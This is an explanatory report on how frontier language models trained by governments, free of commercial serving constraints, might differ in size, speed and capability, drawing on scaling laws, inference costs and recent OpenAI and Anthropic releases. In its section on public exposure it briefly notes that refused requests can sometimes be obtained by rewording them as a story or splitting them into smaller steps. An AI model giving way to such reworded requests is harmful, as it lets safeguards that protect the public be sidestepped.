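# How AI models built without commercial serving constraints might differ in capability and safety

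## What serving constraints are, and who might build without them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write text themselves, such as answers, software, plans and summaries. General-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far are called frontier models, and companies build nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. Most leading developers sell access to their models, so the models have to answer many people cheaply, quickly and in public view. This can affect a model's size, how its developer trains it and which safety work the developer does.

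A government or national laboratory that trained a model for its own use would have no customers to satisfy. Its model might be larger and slower than anything on sale, and perhaps more capable. Outsiders might also test it less. How far this holds depends on what customers demand of a developer, and on how many of those demands would arise in another form without them.

### Training a model and running it

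A model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. Developers first collect and clean text and other data from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this material to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's reasoning and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification. Finally, they add components such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, and deploy the system to outside users or within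 their own organisation.

Running a trained model is called inference. For example, a model is doing inference when it uses what it learned about geography and trains to write a travel plan somebody asked for.

The model writes its plan one token at a time, a token being a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory and do roughly two arithmetic operations with each. Chips cost money by the hour, so every token has a price. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works this out for the simplest case, a single chip handling short requests:

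$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the speed at which the chip reads memory, C the speed at which it does arithmetic, and b the number of requests it handles together (the batch size). The first term is the time for reading memory, and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. Dividing this by b gives the chip time per token.

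Reading a model's parameters from memory takes as long for one request as for 300, so sharing each read among many users greatly reduces the cost per token. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, runs on an Nvidia H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour. At the chip's rated speeds, reading the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds. A single user would get one token per read, or about 47 tokens per second, at about $12 per million tokens. With 300 users, each would get the same speed, and a million tokens would cost about four cents. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users doesn't reduce the cost per token any further.

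Real systems fall short of this ideal. Erdil's fuller model includes the time that chips spend exchanging results and a small helper model that drafts tokens ahead. It gives a cost of 27 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, and $4.53 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4. Both models are old, but newer ones also become cheaper per token when many users' requests run side by side. A developer without customers therefore pays more for each token if it has few requests to run together.

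### Cost, latency and public exposure

Serving is inference that answers requests from outside users or customers. Serving constraints are the limits these people impose on the developer.

The limit on **cost per answer** is the most that a developer can afford to spend on a reply, given what customers pay. Rewording one birthday message for a user of a free chatbot costs a trivial amount. But OpenAI has around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI. If each of them asked for one such reply a week, at 500 tokens, the weekly bill would be about $135,000 at Erdil's rate for Llama 3 70B and $2.3 million at the rate for GPT-4. Chips are also scarce, so those used for free replies are not available to customers who would pay more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported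 in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion this year and that the industry was still not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

**Latency** is the time a user waits, both for the first word of an answer and for each word after it. A driver who asks which exit to take, for example, needs the answer before reaching it. By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Models that reason at length before they answer also make users wait longer. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, points out that generating text at human reading speed used to be fast enough, but no longer is when a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each one the user sees. At 100 tokens per second, a user waits 30 seconds while a model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning.

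**Public exposure** means that people the developer neither knows nor chose can send the model any request, and can then publish the answer, act on it or copy it. A teenager whose request a chatbot has refused may reword it as a story, get the answer and post a screenshot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps sometimes works. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the main danger of releasing powerful models is that individuals will use them maliciously at scale. Competitors also have access, and can train their own smaller models on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers respond with safeguards such as refusals and filters.

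### Inference without customers

A developer with no customers does no serving, but it still runs its model, possibly a great deal. Some of this inference happens during training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce outputs before anyone can reward them, and developers also run models to test them and to write training data. The rest of the inference is the work the model was built to do. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists reasons why a laboratory may want to run a model on its own machines: to keep one version for years, to adapt it to a specialised field, and to avoid depending permanently on a company's service. The laboratory then pays for the chips and electricity needed to generate every token.

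The computational demands of inference stay the same, but different people set the limits. Those limits loosen most where the users are few, patient and trusted. A physicist who leaves a model to modernise an old simulation program over the weekend can accept a slow one, while an analyst watching a cyberattack unfold needs quick answers. A government that gave its model to every civil servant would soon have a user base much like a company's, with similar pressure to keep the cost of each answer low.

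Company spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference for its products, with a larger share going to research the year before. Using press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. With no customers, a developer with OpenAI's chips could therefore have put up to twice as much compute into research, and one with Anthropic's about two thirds more, if it set none aside for its own use of the model. It would also have lost the income from customers. Anthropic's revenue that year was about $4.5 billion, well above what it spent on serving, so its customers helped pay for its research.

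### Five cases between the market and the state

The possibilities include more than a company's product and a secret government system. The table lists five cases, from most to least commercial. Its entries are inferences based on who pays for the model and who uses it.

| Case | Who trains the model | Cost per answer | Latency | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold to the public | A company | Binds | Binds | Binds |
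| Restricted-access model | A company | Binds, but buyers may pay more | Binds, but buyers may wait longer | Weak: the company approves each user |
| Company model adapted for a government | A company, with later changes for the government | Carried over from the commercial original | Carried over from the original | Weak for the adapted version |
| Model commissioned from a contractor | A contractor, at a government's direction and expense | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None, unless the government releases the model |
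| Model trained by government staff | A government body | Only the body's own budget | Only its own users' needs | None, unless the government releases the model |

Restricted access, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, relaxes serving constraints without removing them. Approved users still pay and wait, but the company knows who they are and can cut them off.

US government agencies already use adapted commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of Claude that "refuse less" when handling classified information and are better at reading intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Anthropic now lists them in *Claude for government* beside a version for ordinary agencies. The US Department of Energy has its own tuned versions of frontier models, according to its *Genesis Mission Models Team*. Such tuning changes a model's behaviour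 but normally not its size, so a government that adapts a commercial model gets one whose size a company chose with paying customers in mind, even if the public never uses the adapted version.

From here on, a state-built model is one whose training a government body directs and pays for, whether a contractor or its own staff does the work. The closest current example of a commissioned model is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) is developing "in partnership with Arcee", a US company. It fits the definition imperfectly, since Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* states that the company is securing the computing power itself. The partners also plan to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. That would reintroduce public exposure in a stronger form than a chatbot's, because a developer cannot recall parameters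 once they are published.

### Budgets, deadlines and rivals

A developer "without commercial constraints" is free of the limits that customers set but still faces others, starting with money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, which drew as much power as some 1.5 million American homes. A government would also have to budget for more than one big training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments and other research took the rest.

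State programmes have deadlines as well. Organisations that wanted to supply post-training material for Genesis-Science-1 had to apply by 25 August 2026 and, if selected, deliver by 14 September. Argonne refers to an "accelerated schedule" on its page.

A government may feel more pressure from rivals than a company does. Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission on China called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". A project with that aim would have reason to hurry even without customers.

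### The limits of the evidence

There is no public record of any government training a frontier model by itself, which is some evidence that none has, but not proof. No government body appears among the leading organisations in Stanford HAI's count of models for 2025. But the count has no separate category for governments, lists two of its 95 models under "other", and relies on a hand-compiled database that would not include a secret model.

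The Department of Energy's purchases also suggest that it has no better model of its own. It builds its AI agents on what its fact sheet calls "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that another company, Reflection AI, would provide models to the national laboratories. Some other agency could have a better model and not disclose it.

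Claims about state-built frontier models therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, and each kind has its own weakness:

- Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, allow a calculation of what a developer indifferent to serving costs would build. The runs are measured; the step to a larger state model is inferred.
- Smaller models that public bodies have trained are direct evidence of what governments can do, but well below the frontier.
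- Restricted-access models show how companies behave when public exposure shrinks, though these companies still have customers and reputations to protect.
- Existing law shows which duties would apply on paper.
- Earlier state technology programmes offer a record of how secrecy and oversight worked in practice, with technologies that differ from AI in important ways.

Commercial models are not well documented either. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Outsiders know even less about the models that companies use only internally. Any comparison of the size of a state-built model with that of a commercial one therefore has to rely on estimates for both.

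## How the cost and speed of serving shape a model

Outsiders can estimate how much serving constraints shrink a model even when the company keeps its parameter count private. Researchers have measured how a model's quality depends on its size and the amount of training text, and how much computing each combination takes. These measurements explain why a company with many users trains a smaller model than it otherwise would, and roughly how much quality it gives up.

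### The best model for a given training budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The largest had over 16 billion parameters. They then fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The loss above E is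 the reducible loss, which a developer can reduce.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. For that amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more data would, which happens where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β.

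This comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, far more than developers were using at the time. Hoffmann's team checked the result by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

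*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β in a way that biased the predictions. Correcting the fit changes α from 0.34 to about 0.348 and β from 0.28 to about 0.366. The corrected formula puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann's team had used. For Chinchilla, it gives a loss of 1.974, of which 1.817 is E and 0.157 is reducible. The reducible part is split almost evenly between limited size and limited data.

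### Adding the cost of answers

All of this concerns training alone. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running the model afterwards. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so they looked for the model that minimises

$$6ND + 2N D_{\text{inf}}$$

while the loss stays fixed. Here D_inf is the number of tokens that the model will read and write over its whole life. Since every candidate has the same loss, the developer only has to find the cheapest. Both terms contain N, so a smaller model saves compute twice, but it needs more training data to reach the same quality. The more requests a developer expects, the more that exchange is worth making. Training a smaller model on more data than would be best for the training compute alone is called overtraining.

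In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of inference. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times the data, uses the least total compute. Training it takes about 29% more compute, but each inference token takes 55% less, and the total falls by 28%. The reduction is much smaller when demand is low. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and only 100 billion tokens of inference, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times the data. If inference demand, D_inf, is zero, the second term is zero and the answer is the same as Hoffmann's.

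Overtraining on this scale goes well beyond the range that earlier researchers had tested, so Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They used 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout this range, but more slowly than expected. When the team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, as earlier researchers mostly had, it overstated the gain from very long training.

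Work since 2024 has changed the method more than the conclusion. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) object that the earlier method requires a developer to know in advance how many tokens a model will process in its lifetime. They set a limit on latency instead and include the model's shape in the formula. Among the models they timed, those of the same size differed in latency by up to 3.5 times. Layers run one after another, so a wide model with few layers answers faster than a narrow one with many. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) likewise holds size and data fixed and looks for the most efficient design. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, which is another reason to overtrain.

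In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,900 small models to test how far such formulas can be trusted. They found that a formula fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters predicts badly at other ratios, because size and data always grow together and the fit can't separate their effects. Hoffmann's runs cover a wide enough range of ratios to pass the paper's test, and Kricheli and colleagues expect Sardana's to pass too.

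Developers overtrain in practice. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which is about nine times as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models like Llama 3 8B as deliberately overtrained so that they are cheap to run. GPT-3 and Gopher, which predate Chinchilla, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

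### What a smaller model gives up

A developer without customers could make the opposite choice, and the formula gives an estimate of what it would gain. Start with the best model for some amount of training compute. The condition for the lowest loss implies that limited size accounts for a share β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, and limited data for α/(α+β). Now make the model k times smaller and train it on k times more data. Training compute stays the same, since 6ND doesn't change. The size term grows by a factor of k^α and the data term shrinks by a factor of k^β, so the reducible loss grows by

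$$\frac{\beta k^{\alpha} + \alpha k^{-\beta}}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With the published coefficients and k = 4, this is (0.28 × 1.602 + 0.34 × 0.678) / 0.62, or about 1.096, so the reducible loss is about 9.6% higher than it needed to be.

A percentage increase in loss is easier to interpret when converted into compute. If a developer always chooses the best model size for its training compute, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.154 here. A 9.6% rise in reducible loss is therefore equivalent to a 1.8-fold cut in training compute, and the rise for k = 10 is equivalent to a 4.9-fold cut. The corrected coefficients give slightly larger figures, 1.9 and 5.4.

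According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The last column of the table shows the penalty divided by that growth. Where there are two figures, the first comes from the published coefficients and the second from the corrected ones.

| Model smaller by a factor of | Tokens per parameter | Rise in reducible loss | Equivalent cut in training compute | Equivalent growth in training compute |
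|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 2% to 3% | 1.2-fold | About 1 month |
| 4 | 320 | 10% to 12% | 1.8- to 1.9-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| 10 | 2,000 | 28% to 35% | 4.9- to 5.4-fold | About a year |

Suppose a company and a national laboratory have the same training compute. The laboratory builds a model of the size that performs best for that compute, and the company builds one a quarter as large. The laboratory's advantage is about what the company would gain by waiting four or five months for more chips. The laboratory also needs only a quarter as much training text, but its model does four times as much arithmetic for every token it reads or writes.

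Nobody outside the companies knows which row applies to a current frontier model. Llama 3 8B is close to the last row, but Meta designed it to be small. Llama 3 70B, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, corresponds to k of about 3.3. A company's largest models have fewer users and higher prices than its smaller ones, so they are probably less overtrained and would gain less if the company stopped overtraining.

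The row for k = 4 is better supported than the row for k = 10. By Kricheli and colleagues' count, Hoffmann's runs went up to about 340 tokens per parameter, so k = 4 (320 tokens per parameter) is inside the tested range and k = 10 (2,000) is far outside it. The coefficients that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs give penalties of 1.5-fold for k = 4 and 2.8-fold for k = 10, both milder than those from the Chinchilla coefficients. When fitted only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the coefficients give a 1.7-fold penalty for k = 10, so including the longer runs raised the estimated penalty. Sardana and colleagues report that none of their fits matched the smallest models well.

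All these figures refer to pre-training loss, which isn't linearly related to usefulness. Sardana's team found that as loss gets lower, each reduction brings a larger improvement on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A few per cent of reducible loss could therefore matter more for a frontier model than for the small models in these experiments.

Serving also takes up compute, about half of OpenAI's in 2025. If a developer with the same chips and no customers doubled its main training run and stopped overtraining by a factor of four, the combined gain would be roughly 3.6- to 3.8-fold, or about ten months of growth. This is an upper estimate, and it assumes that someone else pays for the chips.

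### Why large models are slow

A company also has to keep its models fast. The chips have to read the parameters from memory again for every token, so the time per token is at least their size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth.

A training run of 10²⁷ operations is a realistic example. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives this as the pre-training compute GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the best size for that budget at 20 training tokens per parameter is about 2.9 trillion parameters, trained on 58 trillion tokens. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.9 terabytes.

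NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The 2.9-terabyte model doesn't fit on one chip, but a rack of 72 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory and can read about 1,400 terabytes per second. Reading the whole model once takes about 2.1 milliseconds, which would allow at most about 480 tokens per second for each user.

The real figure is lower. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about three quarters of their rated memory speed, which brings the reading time to 2.8 milliseconds. Each chip holds only a slice of every layer, so the chips also have to exchange results about four times per layer. At 6.8 microseconds per exchange, his figure for the older H100 chip, this adds 2.7 milliseconds per token for a model with 100 layers. The user then gets about 180 tokens per second. A model a quarter as large, with the same number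 of layers, would produce about 290.

So the full-sized model wouldn't be unbearably slow at today's memory speeds. On a rack of NVIDIA's previous generation, which reads memory at 576 terabytes per second, the same calculation gives about 105 tokens per second. The difference would matter to a company whose model reasons for 30,000 tokens before it answers, because users would wait nearly five minutes for the full-sized model on the older rack and under two for the smaller model on the new one. It would hardly matter to someone who has left the model to work overnight.

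A government can't buy unlimited speed with a larger budget. Spreading a model over more chips reduces the time spent reading its parameters but increases the time the chips spend exchanging results, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100 chips, and GPT-4 reaches 56 tokens per second on 173. Erdil describes these as limits "even if we do not care about cost". A well-funded developer with no customers can still use a very large model if it accepts slow output.

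Erdil estimated in 2024 that the hardware of the time could run a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens per second and $3,000 per million tokens. At that rate, a 1,500-token memo with ten tokens of reasoning for each token of text would cost about $50 and take between 14 and 28 minutes. Erdil doubted that many customers would pay so much, since the price approaches that of hiring a person, and guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by reasoning for longer. An intelligence agency might be willing to pay $50 for a good memo. But at 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense 100-trillion-parameter model would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, more than a thousand times the run in the example above. The agency would run out of chips for training long before serving costs became the obstacle.

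### Many users and many experts

Batching, or handling many requests together, changes the cost of a large model more than its speed. If each parameter takes one byte, adding requests stops reducing the cost per token once their number equals the chip's arithmetic speed divided by twice its memory bandwidth. This limit doesn't depend on the model's size. It is about 300 requests on an H100 and about 460 on a Rubin chip, which does 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

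A laboratory that sends its model only ten requests at a time therefore pays up to 46 times the minimum chip cost per token on the newer hardware. Customers make large models more affordable because their requests fill the batches. A laboratory could fill them itself by having the model read thousands of documents at once or attempt the same problem many times. But batching helps less with long documents, because the chips must keep a separate record of the text in each request. Exchanging results between chips also takes longer as the batch grows.

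Designers have found a way to loosen the link between size and speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the active parameters. Suppose a model uses one in 32 of its experts at a time. If tokens are equally likely to go to any expert, the share of expert parameters that the chips have to read for a batch of b requests is

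$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{32}\right)^{b}$$

For a single request, the chips read about 3% of the parameters, so the model answers nearly as fast as a much smaller one. For ten requests they read 27%, and for a hundred, 96%. In a large batch the chips read almost everything, but those reads are spread across many users, and computing each token still uses only the active parameters. The memory has to hold the whole model in every case.

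In Erdil's full calculation, which prioritizes speed over cost, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens per second on H100 chips, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B reaches 122 despite having fewer total parameters. NVIDIA now uses a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens to illustrate the training speed of its new racks.

A state developer would have good reason to use a mixture of experts too. Training compute also depends on active parameters, so the design saves money in training as well as in serving. It makes the estimates above less exact, because Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to dense models and a mixture of experts has no single N to put into it. If a company can already offer a model with trillions of parameters at a tolerable speed, a laboratory that drops the speed requirement has less to gain than a comparison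 of dense models would suggest.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The theory seems to fit what happened after GPT-4. In 2024, Erdil used prices and serving speeds to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. He listed the sudden growth in demand as one reason for the change, along with the switch to Chinchilla's advice, longer reasoning, and training on text written by other models. Any of these other factors would have made models smaller relative to their training compute. And because his size estimates are based on prices and speeds, they aren't independent evidence that serving costs determined the sizes.

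OpenAI then tried a larger model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. According to The Decoder, it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, it correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the best result of the four models shown. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was already "evaluating whether to continue serving it in the API long-term" at launch. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in July from the API, the service through which software developers use its models. According to ITdaily's *OpenAI wants to remove largest AI model GPT-4.5 from API* (2025), OpenAI did so because the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency".

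That is fairly direct evidence that serving costs can lead a company to stop selling a large model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasons other than serving costs.

The main one is that post-training had become a better use of money. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods for training models to reason, they could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, drew a similar conclusion in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could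 be the last of its kind* (2025). He said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, so pre-training wasn't the best place to spend compute.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it was short of time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training material takes a while to prepare. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

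Epoch AI mentions inference costs only in a note, as another likely reason, and says it isn't clear how much they mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one for its customers. This possibility weakens the general case for a large gap between company and state models, because a company that distils has already built the large model, and its staff can use it even if customers never do.

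Customers affected GPT-5 less directly, by occupying chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". A state project with as many chips and no customers could have managed the run more easily. With another year as well, it could have combined a larger model with the new post-training. Removing the market's deadlines would therefore probably have changed GPT-5 more than removing the cost of answers.

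### The price of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are a more recent case, with fewer customers at first. From April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it released two versions of the successor. Claude Mythos 5 was for approved users, and Claude Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, was for everyone. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic said that users would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than," the preview in most cases.

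This is what one would expect if serving constraints matter. Anthropic charged a few selected users a high price for an expensive model, and had a cheaper one ready when it opened access to the public. Even then it was short of computing power, so subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost for only two weeks, after which they would need to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. The company also called demand "difficult to predict", which supports Bian and colleagues' objection to formulas that require forecasting it.

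Anthropic hasn't said why the price fell. The model may be smaller or distilled, but the company may also have accepted a lower profit margin, found more efficient ways to run a model of the same size, or moved to better chips. NVIDIA advertises a tenfold reduction in cost per token between its last two generations of racks, which would be more than enough to explain the drop in price.

If size explained all of it, the new model would have 2.5 times fewer active parameters. By the Chinchilla formula, making a model that much smaller at equal training compute hurts it as much as cutting its training compute 1.3-fold. At the industry's rate of growth, a developer makes that up in about two months, roughly the time between the two releases. In that case, Anthropic could have made its model much cheaper to serve without users noticing any loss of quality, and a government that had kept the larger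 model would have been ahead only briefly.

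## Inference costs that remain without customers

A government would train a model in order to use it, so it would still have a reason to keep the model small. Some of the uses that would attract it most take far more inference than answering a question in a chat.

### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares two ways of increasing it. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on earlier ones, or make many separate attempts at the problem. The paper notes that users of early language models expected nearly instant responses, which discouraged developers from letting models reason for long. A user who can wait for an answer doesn't impose that limit but still pays for the tokens.

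The gain from separate attempts is easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. The 500 attempts cost 500 times as much as one.

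More attempts don't help with a problem that the model can never solve. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting that average into the formula gives 65% of problems solved within ten attempts. The true figure is 45%.

If a model generates 500 answers to a task, the right one also has to be identified. For software or mathematics, a test program or proof checker can do this with little effort. But if the task is an intelligence assessment, an analyst would have to read all 500 memos to find the good one.

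### Trial runs for reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training problem several times. It learns little from a problem if every attempt fails, so hard problems need many attempts. At a 1% success rate, 16 attempts include at least one success only 15% of the time.

Because of these trial runs, speed matters even when no user is waiting. The dense model with 2.9 trillion parameters described earlier generates about 180 tokens per second on a rack of 72 Rubin chips, so an attempt at a long software task that takes a million tokens would last about an hour and a half. If training has 1,000 rounds and each starts only after the previous round's attempts finish, generating the attempts would take 64 days, compared with 40 for a model a quarter as large. Developers can let rounds overlap, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version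 of itself.

Reinforcement learning also leads to more inference after training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes other parts of his argument but accepts this one. A government that used today's training methods would therefore get a model that performs at its best only when it produces long outputs.

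### Teams of research agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. A laboratory could give thousands of agents different parts of a research problem and have some of them check the others' results.

A single employee can run up a very large inference bill. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, staff at Meta used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the heaviest user accounted for about 280 billion. That is about what a thousand agents would write in a month at 100 tokens per second without a break. Some employees ran agents simply to use up tokens because they were competing for places on a leaderboard, so the figures are a poor guide to how much inference useful research needs.

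Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. A laboratory with a thousandth of that memory could run 33,000 to 171,000 frontier agents. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can therefore run many more agents if it chooses a more efficient model.

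### The best model for repeated attempts

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, calculates how a developer should train a model that will make repeated attempts. It calls the resulting formulas Train-to-Test scaling laws. The developer has one budget for training and another for inference on each token of an answer:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

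N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The paper adds a term for attempts to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

G and γ are constants that the researchers fit to their results. If the developer uses both budgets in full, the loss is lowest where

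$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{\gamma G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Without the last term, this is the condition for the best model when only training counts. The last term is always positive, so including it makes the term on the left larger, which means a smaller model and more training data. A second method in the paper predicts pass@k directly, accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, and leads to even heavier overtraining.

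The researchers fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. To check the predictions, they had trained 21 of these models themselves on unusually large amounts of data. They then compared models on eight tasks. Four were existing tests, three with science questions and one in which the model completes a passage. The other four were new sets of 1,000 questions, one each on factual recall, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning.

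At equal budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. In arithmetic, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9%, against 18.4% for one with 901 million. The inference budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the large model one. The small model's training budget works out to about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. On one of the science tests, the scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%, so that win means little. Overtrained models also stayed ahead after further training on three of the tasks, although their best size was then somewhat larger.

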